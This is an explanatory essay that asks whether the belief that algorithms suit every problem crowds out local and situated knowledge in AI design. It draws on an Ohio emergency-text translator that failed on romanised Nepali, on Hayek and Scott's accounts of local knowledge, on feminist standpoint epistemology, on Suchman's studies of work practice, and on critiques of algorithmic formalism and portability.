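# Does the belief that algorithms suit every problem crowd out local and situated knowledge in AI design?

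## What do solutionism, universalism and situated knowledge mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds systems for tasks people associate with intelligence, such as translating a text or judging a risk. Developers usually intend these systems to work in many places, so hospitals, courts and city offices may use a translator or risk score made by a company far away. Critics from philosophy, anthropology and computer science object that building systems this way pushes aside what people know from living or working in a particular place. Their objection involves a belief about what technology can fix, a belief about where algorithms (step-by-step procedures that a computer carries out) apply, and some claims about knowledge. A person can accept one of these and reject the rest, so it helps to examine them separately in a real case.

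### A translator in an emergency call centre

By 2025 a city of about 900,000 people in Ohio had begun to offer machine translation to residents who text 911, the emergency number. The vendor advertised 55 languages. In *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) report on a visit to the call centre with two colleagues, native speakers of Arabic and Nepali, who brought phrases from real text messages to try out. The system could handle Nepali only in Devanagari, the language's standard script. Most Nepali speakers in the area belong to a Bhutanese-Nepali community that texts almost entirely in Latin letters, and the colleague who tested the tool was not sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. Arabic went little better, because the system covered only Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety rarely used in text messages. The dispatcher sees both the original and the translation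 but usually cannot read the original, and the person texting is shown neither the translation nor any notice that a machine is involved.

Court and colleagues report on a visit rather than a trial. They give no error rates and never learned for certain which model the service runs on.

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples, called training data, instead of rules that a programmer wrote. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input with a label, meaning the right answer. For instance, the input might be a Nepali sentence and the label its English translation. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program in many small steps to bring its outputs on the examples closer to the labels. (The large language models behind many recent translators learn mostly by predicting the next word of a text, so the next word serves as the label.) A label records what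 somebody managed to write down, which may differ from what people want to know. *AI for the Common Good?!* (Berendt, 2018) mentions software that recommends where police should patrol for drugs. It can send officers to where they have made many arrests, which need not be where people use the most drugs.

Developers want a model to generalise, which means performing well on cases that were absent from its training data. They commonly check for this by holding back some of their examples and testing the model on those. A good score is evidence of how the model will do on new cases that resemble the old ones, but it is little evidence of how it will do on other kinds of cases. For example, a translation model could do very well on held-back text in Devanagari and fail to understand the same words in Latin letters. Language researchers expect such drops in performance, as Court and colleagues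 note, but the officials who buy the products are often unaware of them.

Portability is a related property that lets people move a method or model to a new setting with little change. The method may be more portable than the model. For example, the procedure that produced the Ohio translator would presumably also work on Nepali in Latin letters if somebody collected the examples.

### From the technological fix to solutionism

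Court and colleagues count "technological solutionism" among the misconceptions behind cases like this one. The idea is older than the word. According to Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, Weinberg coined "technological fix" in 1965, when he was director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. A year later, in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that social problems are hard because solving them means persuading many people to behave differently, while technical problems involve far fewer decisions. He therefore favored devices that reduce the need for persuasion. An intra-uterine device, for example, requires a woman to be motivated only once, while the pill requires it every day. Safer cars protect drivers whom no campaign will make careful, and Californians who insist on green lawns could be given desalinated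 seawater. Weinberg even proposed the hydrogen bomb as the nearest thing to a quick fix for war, because it frightened leaders without requiring them to become more virtuous.

Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, finds a hint in Weinberg's argument that engineers might one day replace social scientists. Weinberg's essay is more cautious. He grants that fixes tend to be incomplete and to swap one social problem for another, and he concludes that technology can buy time but will never replace social engineering. In a passing admission that seems meant as praise of technology but reads today as a warning, he also doubts that Americans would have worried so much about an energy shortage if nuclear power had not been there as the answer.

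The writer Evgeny Morozov criticizes that reversal of question and answer in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), excerpted in Policy Options. He describes an ideology that recasts complex social situations as neat problems with computable solutions. He calls it solutionism, a term of abuse he borrowed from architecture and urban planning. Solutionism means treating a social problem as one that a technical fix can solve, before asking whether it is that kind of problem.

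Morozov objects not only to fixes that fail but also to attempts to fix things that he thinks already work. He told an interviewer in The Daily Beast's *The Internet Won't Save Us* (2013) that politicians speak ambiguously partly because they have to bargain with rival factions, so software that exposes every contradiction might make politics worse. Even when the problem is real, the choice of fix is a political choice. A "smart fork" that warns people when they eat too fast makes obesity the eater's responsibility and leaves the food industry alone. In the same interview, he said he did not object to technological solutions to social problems as such.

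Morozov's evidence, though, comes mostly from manifestos, pitches and books by enthusiasts. In *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll pressed him on this. She had spent time with members of the Quantified Self movement, who log data about their own lives, and found them playful and full of doubt about their numbers. Morozov replied that he couldn't stand them, but conceded that judging them by their manifestos was perhaps unfair. This concession is awkward for a critic of abstraction. He has shown that people in technology often talk like solutionists, but he has shown less about how they work.

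Berendt, a computer scientist, looks more closely at how engineers work. They have to turn an unwelcome situation into a defined step from state A to state B. She lists seven things "the drug problem" could mean, including that people use drugs, that users commit crimes, that users die early, and that there aren't enough drugs available. Someone who settles on early death will hand out naloxone, which reverses overdoses, while someone who settles on drug use may send the police. The choice rests on assumptions that nobody can fully formalise, and people tend to forget afterwards that they made it. Berendt does not suggest that engineers could skip defining the problem, because a definition also makes their work precise. Her drugs example is an invented composite, so it explains how a problem gets narrowed to one definition but not how often this happens. She also surveyed 99 contributions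 to conferences on AI "for good" and concluded that researchers too seldom question how a problem is defined.

Universalism, as Ben Green and Salomé Viljoen use the word, is the assumption that algorithms apply to all situations and problems. It differs from solutionism, though the two often occur together, and Morozov moves from one to the other when he complains that people expect what works in Palo Alto to work in Penang. Weinberg was a solutionist but not a universalist, because he favored technological fixes but thought they depended on the place. He expected desalination to suit dry regions near a coast, and the intra-uterine device to do a great deal in India but less in cultures where a husband's standing rose with the number of his children. Someone can also be a universalist without being a solutionist. A statistician may believe that, with enough data, a model could predict evictions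 in any city, and also believe that these predictions would not provide anyone with housing.

So an objection to one belief may not apply to the other. Suppose a firm in Ohio built a translator especially for Bhutanese-Nepali text messages. The objection to universalism would not apply, but the city might still be wrong to buy the translator if the money would do more good spent on interpreters.

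### Local knowledge in Hayek and Scott

The Ohio translator lacked a small fact about how thousands of people write to one another, which any of them could have supplied. That fact is an example of local knowledge, meaning what people know about a particular place, group or job from living or working in it.

The best-known defender of local knowledge was Hayek, a free-market economist who argued against central planning. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) distinguishes scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone next week. Hayek argued that such knowledge cannot reach a planner as statistics, because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location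 or quality, and those differences may be crucial to the decision. The planner must therefore leave some decisions to the "man on the spot". Hayek added that this man also needs information about the wider economy, which prices give him in condensed form. A manufacturer who sees the price of tin rise uses less of it, without having to know whether a mine closed or someone found a new use for tin.

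Hayek's argument applies only partly to machine learning. He was writing about aggregate figures sent to a central board. A model can learn from millions of separate records and preserve distinctions that a planner in 1945 would have averaged away, including the habit of writing Nepali in Latin letters if the training data contains such messages. But somebody still decides beforehand what to record and which things count as the same, as the vendor did when it listed Nepali as a single item among 55 languages.

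James C. Scott, a political scientist who studied peasant life in Southeast Asia, wrote about the practical skill that people acquire by doing similar but never identical tasks. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998) he called it *metis*, the Greek word for the cunning of Odysseus. One example he gives is the harbour pilot, who takes over from an ocean-going captain at the port entrance. The pilot knows that harbour's currents and sandbars, but would be of little use in another port. Much metis is very hard to put into words. Scott repeats a story from medical training about a physician who was unusually good at diagnosing early syphilis but could not say how he did it. Two colleagues watched him for weeks before they worked out that he was noticing a slight tremor of the eyes.

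After that, any doctor could look for the tremor. Knowledge that begins in one person's practice can become general, and some of it applies widely from the start. Scott's other favourite example is advice that Native Americans are said to have given the New England settlers: plant corn when the oak leaves are the size of a squirrel's ear. The advice works across temperate North America because planters look at the oaks around them, whereas an almanac's fixed date would need correcting for every hill and valley.

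Scott also recognised that standardised names can be more useful than local ones. He gives an example in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Residents of Guilford, Connecticut, call the road to Durham the Durham Road, which is all the information they need. But several nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an injured driver calling 911 needs to use the state's name, "Route 77", to identify the road for the ambulance.

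Concern about local knowledge extends beyond feminism and the left. Hayek wanted free markets, while Scott called himself a "crude Marxist" and held that large-scale capitalism flattens local difference as thoroughly as any state. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999) nevertheless placed Scott's book at the end of the long fight of Hayek's Austrian school against planners.

Feminist writers added to the idea of local knowledge, though the vocabulary tends to hide this. Scott describes the pilot's skill as "local and situated knowledge", as if the two adjectives meant the same thing. Local knowledge is a kind of knowledge, which the pilot has and the captain lacks. Situated knowledge, a phrase from the philosopher and historian of science Donna Haraway, refers to the thesis that people make all knowledge, including expert knowledge, from a particular social and material position.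 In related work by Sandra Harding, a standpoint is a critical understanding of social relations that a group reaches by reflecting on its position, so membership alone does not confer it. In Ohio, the local knowledge is that people text in Latin letters. According to the thesis, treating Devanagari as the normal form of Nepali also reflects a particular position, perhaps that of the places where publishers and schools produce the text that developers collect.

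Hayek accepts that local knowledge exists, but nothing in his essay requires the thesis. He grants that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge available. The two ideas also require different evidence. Anyone with the right data can test whether adding romanised Nepali improves the translator, but a better translator would neither confirm nor refute the thesis, which is a claim about how people come to know things in general.

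### What "crowding out" could mean

The charge that universal methods crowd out local knowledge has three senses, and each needs its own proof.

Exclusion means that designers leave local knowledge out while they make a tool. Showing that this happened requires evidence about the design process, including who took part, what they could have contributed, and whether the developers ignored it or never asked. The Ohio case lacks this evidence. The visitors met city staff and a vendor's representative after the city had adopted the product, and the staff told them that Microsoft, whose translation service the vendor uses, gives no access to the model or its training data. Perhaps no Nepali speaker ever advised on the model, or perhaps one did but there was no money to collect the messages. Even if designers did exclude local knowledge, universalism may not be the reason, because they can also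 leave people out when they have a tight deadline or a small budget. Participatory design, in which the people who will use a system or live with its effects take part in decisions about it, is a remedy for exclusion in particular.

Substitution means that a tool's output replaces local judgment in decisions. Evidence of it has to come from comparing the same decisions with and without the tool in use, and from what happens when someone who knows the place disagrees with the tool. When an Ohio city let residents text 911, its stated purpose was to add an option, though one local news story said they could now text "instead of relying on language interpreters", which would be substitution. The city still pays for interpreters on voice calls, who served about 4,000 of some 670,000 calls in 2024, and dispatchers urge anyone who texts to phone if they safely can. If the number of interpreted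 calls fell sharply while the number of residents with little English held steady, that could be a sign of substitution.

Erosion is the slowest of the three. People stop producing the knowledge, or stop passing it on, because a tool is available. The Bugis sea captains of Indonesia used to forecast tides using a scheme they had memorized, and the older ones now remark that "with charts and compasses, anyone can steer". To show that a tool caused erosion, researchers would have to measure for years what people can do without it, preferably comparing them with a similar community that never had it, because Scott names many other causes for the decline of metis, including schooling, mass media and the spread of markets. He also thinks many of these losses are welcome, as when people no longer need to make fire with flint.

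A model's failure in a new place is not, by itself, evidence for any of these. It shows that the model lacked some local knowledge it needed, but people may still have and use that knowledge. Nepali speakers in Ohio, for example, still text in Latin letters, and their interpreters can still read the messages. The compass, by contrast, worked wherever the Bugis sailed, and so younger sailors had less reason to learn the old way.

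## What does feminist epistemology claim about knowledge?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that asks what knowledge is and how people come to have it. Feminist epistemologists study how gender and other social positions affect what people know, and they defend the thesis that all knowledge is situated. Elizabeth Anderson points out in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* (revised 2024), that they do not regard simple facts such as "grass is green" as gendered. They are more interested in cases where the knower makes a difference. For example, a thief sees a lock as a frustrating obstacle, while its owner finds it comforting. Both may be right about the lock, but they would describe it differently and want to know different things about it.

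Discussions of the field often fail to distinguish three theses. The situatedness thesis is that everyone's knowledge comes from some position. The advantage thesis is that some positions make some questions easier to answer. The achievement thesis is that people have to work for that advantage, because occupying the position is not enough. Someone who thinks every position distorts the world equally accepts situatedness but rejects advantage. The belief that being poor is enough to understand poverty is compatible with the advantage thesis but not with the achievement thesis.

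### Haraway and the view from nowhere

In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) partly disputes her own side, where some scholars treated every scientific claim as a move in a contest for power. She had hoped this approach would help feminists challenge the claims of hostile scientists, but she grew nervous about where it led. If science was only text, feminists had "one more excuse for not learning any post-Newtonian physics" and could even stop repairing their own cars. She wanted to admit that every claim has a history while keeping "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world".

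Haraway uses eyesight to explain objectivity. People often imagine objectivity as a view of everything from no body and no location, which she calls the "god trick". One of her examples is the colour pictures of the outer planets in a book for the National Geographic Society's centenary. Readers seem to look straight at a planet, but they are seeing digital signals that people reassembled and coloured. Haraway uses the pictures to show that every eye, natural or artificial, takes in some things and misses others, not to claim that they are fake. She learned this partly from walking her dogs, which see little colour but have a huge area of the brain for smell.

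Haraway concludes that "only partial perspective promises objective vision" because it allows accountability. If researchers say where they are looking from and with what instruments, others can ask what they might have missed. Researchers who claim to see from nowhere give critics nothing to ask about, and Haraway calls such claims "unlocatable, and so irresponsible". But a map can be accurate even if nobody knows who drew it, so her argument explains how to criticise a claim better than it explains which claims are true.

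Haraway rejects relativism, the view that because all knowledge comes from a position, each position has its own truth and nobody can correct anybody else. She calls it another god trick, "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". To declare all positions equally good, a relativist would presumably have to compare them from outside. Haraway also includes a chart that sets "universal rationality" and "master theory" against "local knowledges" and similar items. She warns that the chart is misleading because it makes the two columns look symmetrical and mutually exclusive, so it is a mistake to read it as a preference for the local column.

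Haraway thinks that people with little power often see social arrangements better than powerful people do. They know what it is like to be overlooked, so they have "a decent chance" of noticing when someone claims to see everything. But she warns against romanticising them, because seeing from below takes skill that people don't gain simply by being women or labourers. She therefore accepts advantage and achievement as well as situatedness, though her case for advantage is a few sentences about what seems likely.

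### Harding's strong objectivity

In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), Sandra Harding looks for a procedure that researchers could follow. Feminist biologists and social scientists, whose research had openly political aims, had found a great deal of sexist bias in work that was supposed to be neutral. Harding asks why the researchers who did that work had missed it, and she thinks carelessness is only part of the answer. When several teams repeat an experiment, a result that depends on one team's values stands out because the other teams fail to get it. But if all the teams share an assumption, they will all get the same wrong result. A scientific community that excludes all women and all African Americans, for example, is unlikely to notice the sexist and racist assumptions its members share.

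The rules of scientific method also apply mostly to testing hypotheses, and much less to the earlier stage, when researchers choose a problem and define its main concepts. Berendt's engineers were at this earlier stage when they settled on one meaning of "the drug problem".

Harding's remedy is to "start thought from marginalized lives". She illustrates it with the sociologist Dorothy Smith's work. Women do most of the cooking, cleaning and care of children and the sick, which frees men in ruling groups for abstract work. The better women do this, the less these men notice it as work, and the men may come to think women do it by nature. A researcher who starts from these women's daily lives will ask why the work falls to them and how that affects the economy, the state and the schools.

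Harding says that marginalised lives provide the problems and the research agendas, "not the solutions". Researchers still have to look for answers, which may lie elsewhere, for instance in the beliefs of policymakers. They also have to study themselves as they study everyone else, and ask what made the old account seem plausible to them. Harding calls the result "strong objectivity" because it keeps the usual checks and adds others.

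Harding's claim is more modest than the view people often attribute to her. She doesn't claim that oppressed people are always right, or that only they can do the research. She points out that Hegel argued that the slave's activities reveal more about slavery than the master's do without being a slave himself, and that Marx was not a factory worker. She also rejects relativism. She writes that feminist claims usually contradict the claims they replace, just as the claim that the Earth is flat contradicts the claim that it is round. She accepts that people believe different things, but denies that this makes their beliefs equally good.

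A harder problem is how to choose the lives to start from. Anderson reports an objection from Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, that standpoint theory has no noncircular way to decide which standpoints deserve privilege. The circularity seems to be that a researcher needs a theory of a society to know which groups' lives will reveal most about it, and somebody had to make that theory from some standpoint. Harding could reply that a starting point only supplies questions, so a bad choice would waste time without producing false answers. But she also says that research that starts from marginalised lives gives "less partial and distorted" results, and that claim needs evidence.

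### Collins's outsider within

The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins describes people well placed to do what Harding recommends. *Learning from the Outsider Within* (Collins, 1986) begins with domestic service, which employed almost 60 percent of working Black women in the United States in 1940. These women cooked, cleaned and raised children in white households. Many could see from close up that their employers owed their position mostly to racism and very little to talent. But they knew they could never belong to these families. Collins calls people in this situation "outsiders within".

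One of her examples comes from Judith Rollins, a Black researcher who took jobs as a domestic worker for six months. Once, while Rollins was eating lunch in the kitchen, her employers talked as if she were not there. She took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes, and they did not seem to notice. Her position gave her access to the conversation, but she also knew what was worth writing down.

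Collins makes a similar argument about sociology. Sociologists had attributed Black women's poverty partly to low motivation to achieve. This was less likely to convince a Black woman who had met discrimination herself and knew that her mother and grandmother had too. But a woman outside sociology lacked the professional standing to challenge it. The sociologists who produced the explanation had that standing but little reason to doubt their work. Collins thinks the best-placed critics are Black women who master sociology and still take their own experience seriously. There were few of them. Of the 145 Black sociologists who received doctorates between 1945 and 1972, 21 were women.

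Collins's argument illustrates the achievement thesis. She says that a Black women's standpoint may not be clear to Black women themselves, and that Black women intellectuals have the job of clarifying it. Some outsiders within leave sociology, and others try hard to think like other sociologists. Those who keep both ways of seeing gain a reason to doubt the accepted account, but they still need data to show that it is wrong. Collins supports her argument with history, memoirs and other scholars' studies, but she does not systematically compare work by outsiders within to work by other sociologists.

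Collins assumes that Black women share some perceptions, although class, region, age and sexual orientation affect how they express them. Critics of standpoint theory worry about essentialism, the idea that all members of a group share a fixed nature. They worry that "the standpoint of women" may be that of white, middle-class women who did not notice they were speaking for all women. In 1997 the political theorist Susan Hekman argued that if theorists recognise a separate standpoint for every difference among women, they may end up with so many that the idea loses its critical force.

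Harding had already said that there is no typical woman's life and that researchers should start from many different ones, even when these conflict. In *Why Standpoint Matters*, the philosopher Alison Wylie (2003) states the advantage thesis more carefully. Her "inversion thesis" is that people whom a society marginalises may know some things better than privileged people do, because of what they typically experience and how they understand it. The word "may" means that the advantage isn't automatic, and "typically" doesn't imply an essence, since a group can have typical experiences without one, just as most nurses have worked night shifts. According to Anderson, Wylie also found that feminist epistemologists had come to agree in rejecting both essentialism and automatic privilege. Anyone who claims an advantage therefore has to show it for a particular group and a particular problem.

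Anderson lists what someone who claims that a group has an advantage in knowledge would have to specify, including who has the advantage, on what subject, compared with whom, what produces it and how other people could gain it. A claim about car mechanics easily meets these requirements. They know better than most drivers what is wrong with a car, because they have repaired many. A claim about the Nepali speakers in Ohio also meets them if the subject is how people in their community write text messages, but not if it is how to train a translation model.

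Neither explanation depends on oppression. A community of wealthy people with unusual texting habits would know just as much about those habits. So a defender of local knowledge often doesn't need standpoint theory, only the ordinary point that people get good at what they practice. Standpoint theory becomes relevant when the subject is power, such as why a city bought a translator without asking the people who would use it.

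### Longino and the bias paradox

Feminist critics of science condemn sexist bias in research but recommend research guided by feminist values, which looks like another bias. If all bias is bad, they should give up their own, but if bias is inevitable, it is hard to see what was wrong with the sexist kind. The philosopher Louise Antony, who made this "bias paradox" well known, responds that not all bias is bad for knowledge. *Feminist Epistemology*, an encyclopedia article, summarises a related answer from standpoint theorists, that someone's social position can explain a belief without discrediting it. For example, a mechanic's job explains what she believes about brakes, but her belief may still be true.

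That leaves the problem of telling helpful biases from harmful ones. Longino's answer starts from the way scientists use evidence, which Anderson illustrates with a case from sixteenth-century astronomy. If the Earth travels around the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. Astronomers looked for the shift but could not see it. Some concluded that the Earth stands still, and others that the stars are very far away. Both conclusions fit the observation, but the astronomers reached different ones because they had different background assumptions. Logic alone doesn't settle which assumptions to use, so people's values can influence the choice.

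Longino concludes that objectivity belongs to a community and not to its individual members. No one has to be free of bias, provided that people with different biases hold one another to account. Her view is a rival to Harding's because it does not require anyone to decide in advance whose position is best, only that there are critics who disagree and colleagues who have to answer them. But it faces the problem that Harding found in repeated experiments. If everybody in the community shares an assumption, nobody will criticise it. So the community needs members with different backgrounds and values, though that may not be enough. *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, a short book from Cambridge University Press, points out that institutions also have to make sure members do not ignore some of their colleagues.

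Longino's and Harding's approaches may be closer than they look. Anderson describes Kristen Intemann's proposal to combine them in a "feminist standpoint empiricism". Empiricists hold that experience is the main or only justification for knowledge. Intemann thinks feminist empiricists should also accept that better values lead to better theories. She goes further and argues that a community can sometimes have good epistemic reasons to exclude sexist values. This is riskier, because a community that excludes a view loses the chance to find out whether the view was partly right.

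Under Anderson's more cautious test, values may guide what researchers ask but must not prevent them from discovering that they were wrong. For example, women scientists who test the claim that women cannot do mathematics assume that they can do the mathematics in their own study, but anyone can check their calculations, so they could still be proved wrong. In another of her examples, conservatives study divorce as a cause of women's poverty, while feminists study women's exclusion from better-paid jobs. Their values lead them to different causes, and the evidence may support both. Her test seems the most usable answer to the paradox because people can apply it to any value without first agreeing on whether that value is right.

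### Whether oppression gives an advantage

The philosopher of science Cassandra Pinnick has demanded empirical evidence for standpoint theory's claim that research is better when it starts from marginalised lives. The demand is fair, because Harding makes claims that evidence could support or undermine. For example, she says that values that advance democracy "have systematically generated less partial and distorted beliefs than others". To check this, a historian would have to count the cases where such values led scientists astray as well as the successes.

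Some philosophers have tried to make the claims easier to test. Anderson mentions Miriam Solomon, who suggests that people who achieve a feminist standpoint have traits that go with creative thinking. In the most direct comparison, Kristina Rolin and Wylie looked at research on why so few women work in science. They judged that researchers working from a feminist standpoint produced theories that fit the evidence better than other researchers' theories did. This supports the claims, but it comes from one topic, on which feminists would be expected to do well, and the judges were sympathetic. The feminist researchers may also have cared more about the subject and worked harder on it, which would be hard to separate from the effect of a standpoint.

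Even if oppressed people know more about oppression, it is unclear why. They may have more experience of it and more reason to think about it. In that case, other people could in principle catch up by listening and studying. Or the advantage may come from knowing what oppression feels like, which outsiders cannot learn so easily. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, ask whether oppressed people also have an "affective advantage", one that involves emotions. Anger, for instance, might alert someone to an injustice that others overlook, but it might also lead them to see one that is not there.

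The explanation matters less when people have little information. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, notes that social position can serve as a proxy for sources of knowledge that nobody can observe directly. An official who wants to understand evictions, and knows nothing else about two residents, has good reason to ask the one from the neighbourhood with more evictions. This gives the official a reason to seek out that resident's evidence, but not enough reason to defer to them.

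### Suchman and knowledge in practice

The arguments so far mostly concern what people believe. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who spent twenty years inside a multinational technology company, studies what people know how to do. She is known for the idea of situated action, in which people work out what to do as circumstances arise and a plan is one of the things they use, as a cook uses a recipe. Suchman (2011), in *Practice and its Overflows*, gives the example of an airport, where a schedule helps the staff organise their work and also sets a standard for how the work should turn out. Someone who read only the schedule would know what was supposed to happen that day, but not how the staff dealt with a late plane.

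Software designers who have only a description of the work are in a similar position. In the 1990s Suchman and her colleagues studied a large law firm where temporary workers read thousands of documents for each case and coded them for a database. The attorneys called this mindless labour and thought it well suited to automation or outsourcing. The coders worked on a lower floor, where the attorneys seldom went. Suchman (2000), in *Located Accountabilities in Technology Production*, reports that the more her team looked at the coding, the more interpretation and judgment they found in it. The team also noticed that the attorneys did plenty of tedious work themselves.

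The researchers worked with the coders' supervisor on a prototype that would automate some of the tedious work and leave the judgment to the coders. Then the firm's director of technology told them that senior managers were thinking of sending the work to the Philippines, and asked them not to tell the supervisor. They kept the plan from her, but they used their progress report to explain how much judgment the work involved, and went over it with her before presenting it. Meanwhile, the coders saved money by entering codes straight into the database instead of filling in paper forms first. When the project ended, the coders' jobs seemed safe for the time being.

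Suchman shows convincingly that the attorneys' description left out something important about the work. She does not show that the coders made better databases than an outside company would have, because nobody compared them. The researchers had also taken a side by then, since they were trying to speak partly on the supervisor's behalf, but Suchman is open about this, as she recommends designers be.

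Suchman contrasts three stances for designers. In "design from nowhere", anonymous designers deliver solutions to anonymous users, and nobody in particular is responsible for the result. In "detached intimacy", designers are deeply involved with their own profession and company but cut off from outsiders who might seriously challenge them. She favours "located accountability", in which designers find out where they stand among the many people who make and use a system, and take responsibility for their part in it. Haraway's argument concerns what people learn to see, and Suchman extends it to "what we learn how to build".

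This also changed how Suchman thought about passing on knowledge. Her colleagues in design wanted anthropologists to study users and give them a list of implications. For several years she saw her inability to do this as a personal failing. She later decided that the request was the problem, because what the anthropologists learned depended on their continuing work with people at the site and could not simply be separated from it. She proposes "partial translation", in which designers and workers learn enough of each other's work to build something together. This is slow, and a company that wants to sell the same product to a thousand law firms could hardly do it at each one. Suchman recognises the commercial pressure but does not say how her approach would scale.

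### What follows for a method that claims to hold everywhere

If the situatedness thesis is right, particular people chose the problem that each general method solves, the categories it uses and its test of success. Anyone who claims that the method works everywhere is claiming that these choices will suit people who had no part in them. People can check this claim by asking where the method came from, which cases its makers tried, and who would notice if it failed. Leif Hancox-Li and I. Elizabeth Kumar have asked questions of this kind about methods for explaining machine-learning models.

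A method developed in one place may still work in another, as the compass shows. Haraway does not object to the search for universality in science. She describes science as a search for translation and for meanings that can move from place to place, and calls this reductionism only when one language becomes the compulsory standard for all the others. The Ohio translator, which accepted Nepali only in Devanagari, comes close to imposing such a standard. A translator that also accepted Latin letters would be more general, and Haraway would presumably prefer it.

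The situatedness thesis applies to residents as much as to engineers, so it also doesn't show by itself that local beliefs are right, or more accurate than the output of a general method. The attorneys and coders Suchman studied all had local knowledge of the same law firm, but they disagreed about whether coding took judgment. As far as Suchman could tell, the attorneys were wrong, even though they could have gone downstairs to check.

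## Why do AI researchers prefer methods that work everywhere?

Computer science students learn early to leave out details. A program that sorts a list works equally well on surnames and prices because the programmer ignored what the items mean. Computer scientists call this abstraction, and it explains how the same code can serve a bank and a library. Critics think the habit does harm when the data describes people, but its defenders can cite most of what works in AI as evidence of its value.

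### Algorithmic formalism

In *Algorithmic Realism*, Green and Viljoen (2020) call the habit "algorithmic formalism". Formalising a problem means stating its inputs, outputs and goal mathematically so that a computer can solve it. They argue that people who reason this way tend to adopt three attitudes, each leading to its own kind of harm.

Objectivity and neutrality is the belief that algorithms are neutral tools and that their designers take no side. For example, designers of software that predicts where crime will happen have to adopt a definition of crime and an idea of what the police should do about it. If they adopt the usual ones, they help keep existing policies in place, though they may feel they have stayed out of politics.

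Internalism means considering only what fits the language of algorithms, such as speed and accuracy, and treating everything else as fixed. Some researchers who study tools for predicting reoffending have described the reoffending rate as a constraint outside their control. Treating the rate as fixed is reasonable when a court needs a prediction today, but it keeps policies that might lower the rate out of the discussion. Traffic planners made a similar mistake for much of the past century. Their models rarely accounted for the extra driving that a wider road attracts, so the planners greatly overestimated how much the road would help.

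Universalism leads researchers to ask how to design an algorithm for a setting, but rarely whether the setting needs one. This is harmful because efficiency and accuracy push out other values. For instance, small talk between city staff and residents is inefficient, but it can build trust and help staff provide services fairly.

Green and Viljoen warn, in a single sentence, that formal methods may end up "crowding out other forms of knowledge and inquiry", especially "local forms of situated knowledge". This is the best-known version of the charge, but they present it as a risk and describe no case in which people stopped using or producing such knowledge. Their evidence that universalism is common is also fairly thin. It includes textbooks that advertise the reach of their subject, which is normal for textbooks, and a personal communication about ethics classes in which students asked whether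 to use an algorithm at all and were told that the question was out of scope. Green and Viljoen also grant that working computer scientists often mix formal methods with close attention to context.

They say formalism is "not itself intrinsically bad". It can make a confusing problem clear, and nobody could forecast the weather or distribute water without it. But they object when people use it in complicated social settings without noticing what it omits.

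One proposed remedy comes from the history of American law. From about 1860 to the First World War, most judges and legal scholars treated law as a science in which they could deduce the right answer from a few general principles. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court used freedom of contract to strike down a limit on working hours. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, writing that "General propositions do not decide concrete cases". The legal realists who followed him argued that a principle such as liberty can support opposite rulings, so judges make policy whether they admit it or not and should consider the effects of their rulings. For example, a formalist might apply a rule that a landowner owes nothing to an injured trespasser, while a realist would want to know whether the trespasser was a child attracted by something dangerous on the land.

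Legal realism helped to overturn *Lochner* but left many formal rules in place. The parallel shows that a profession can change how it reasons, but it is weaker evidence on whether "algorithmic realism" would improve decisions. Letting judges consider context gives them more discretion, which a prejudiced judge can abuse, and this is one reason people turn to algorithms. Green reports in *Algorithmic Imaginaries* that supporters say algorithms can replace biased human decisions and force people to state trade-offs they would otherwise leave vague. Green answers that an algorithm clarifies only the trade-offs inside its frame. A risk score may help a court weigh fairness against crime, but it cannot account for the option of abolishing pretrial detention.

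One of the two authors had tried the realist approach as a data scientist for a city's emergency medical service, which wanted shorter ambulance response times. The obvious project was an algorithm to optimise dispatch, but the analysis showed that crews spent a great deal of effort on 911 calls for people struggling with homelessness, mental illness or addiction, who needed social services more than urgent medical care. The service created a unit that went to these calls by bicycle or car and connected people with social services. Green and Viljoen don't say how much response times improved. The crews presumably knew what kind of calls they were answering, but statistical analysis of incident records, a general method, showed how much effort those calls took and where the new unit should work.

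### The portability trap

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make a narrower argument from inside the field, as several of them work on fair machine learning, which tries to build models that treat groups fairly. They describe five "traps" that researchers fall into when they abstract away the social setting. In the framing trap, researchers guarantee that a risk score is fair but ignore the judge, who follows it in some cases and not in others. In the formalism trap, they reduce fairness to a formula, although the same firing can be legal or illegal depending on the reason for it. In the ripple effect trap, they forget that people react to a tool, as defendants might if they learn that a questionnaire about their friends' arrests affects their score. The other two, the portability and solutionism traps, bear most directly on universalism.

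Programmers learn to admire reusable code, which saves work and which many find more elegant. Machine learning encourages this preference for reuse because researchers sort problems by the type of task. Predicting whether someone will reoffend, default on a loan or be a bad employee is a choice between two labels, so a better algorithm for two-label problems seems to improve all three predictions. Popular software libraries also let a bank and a court use the same code to turn their data into predictions.

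Selbst and colleagues argue that a model made fair in one setting may not be fair in another. Every method for making a model fair depends on assumptions about the world. One method may assume that the recorded data is close to the truth, and another that groups are basically alike in whatever the model predicts. Each assumption is true in some places but not others. A careful designer of a system for a particular court will therefore choose assumptions that are true of that court, and account for how its judges and other staff behave. But the system will then be wrong wherever those facts are different, which can include another court that does the same job. The designer therefore cannot make the system both fully fair and fully portable.

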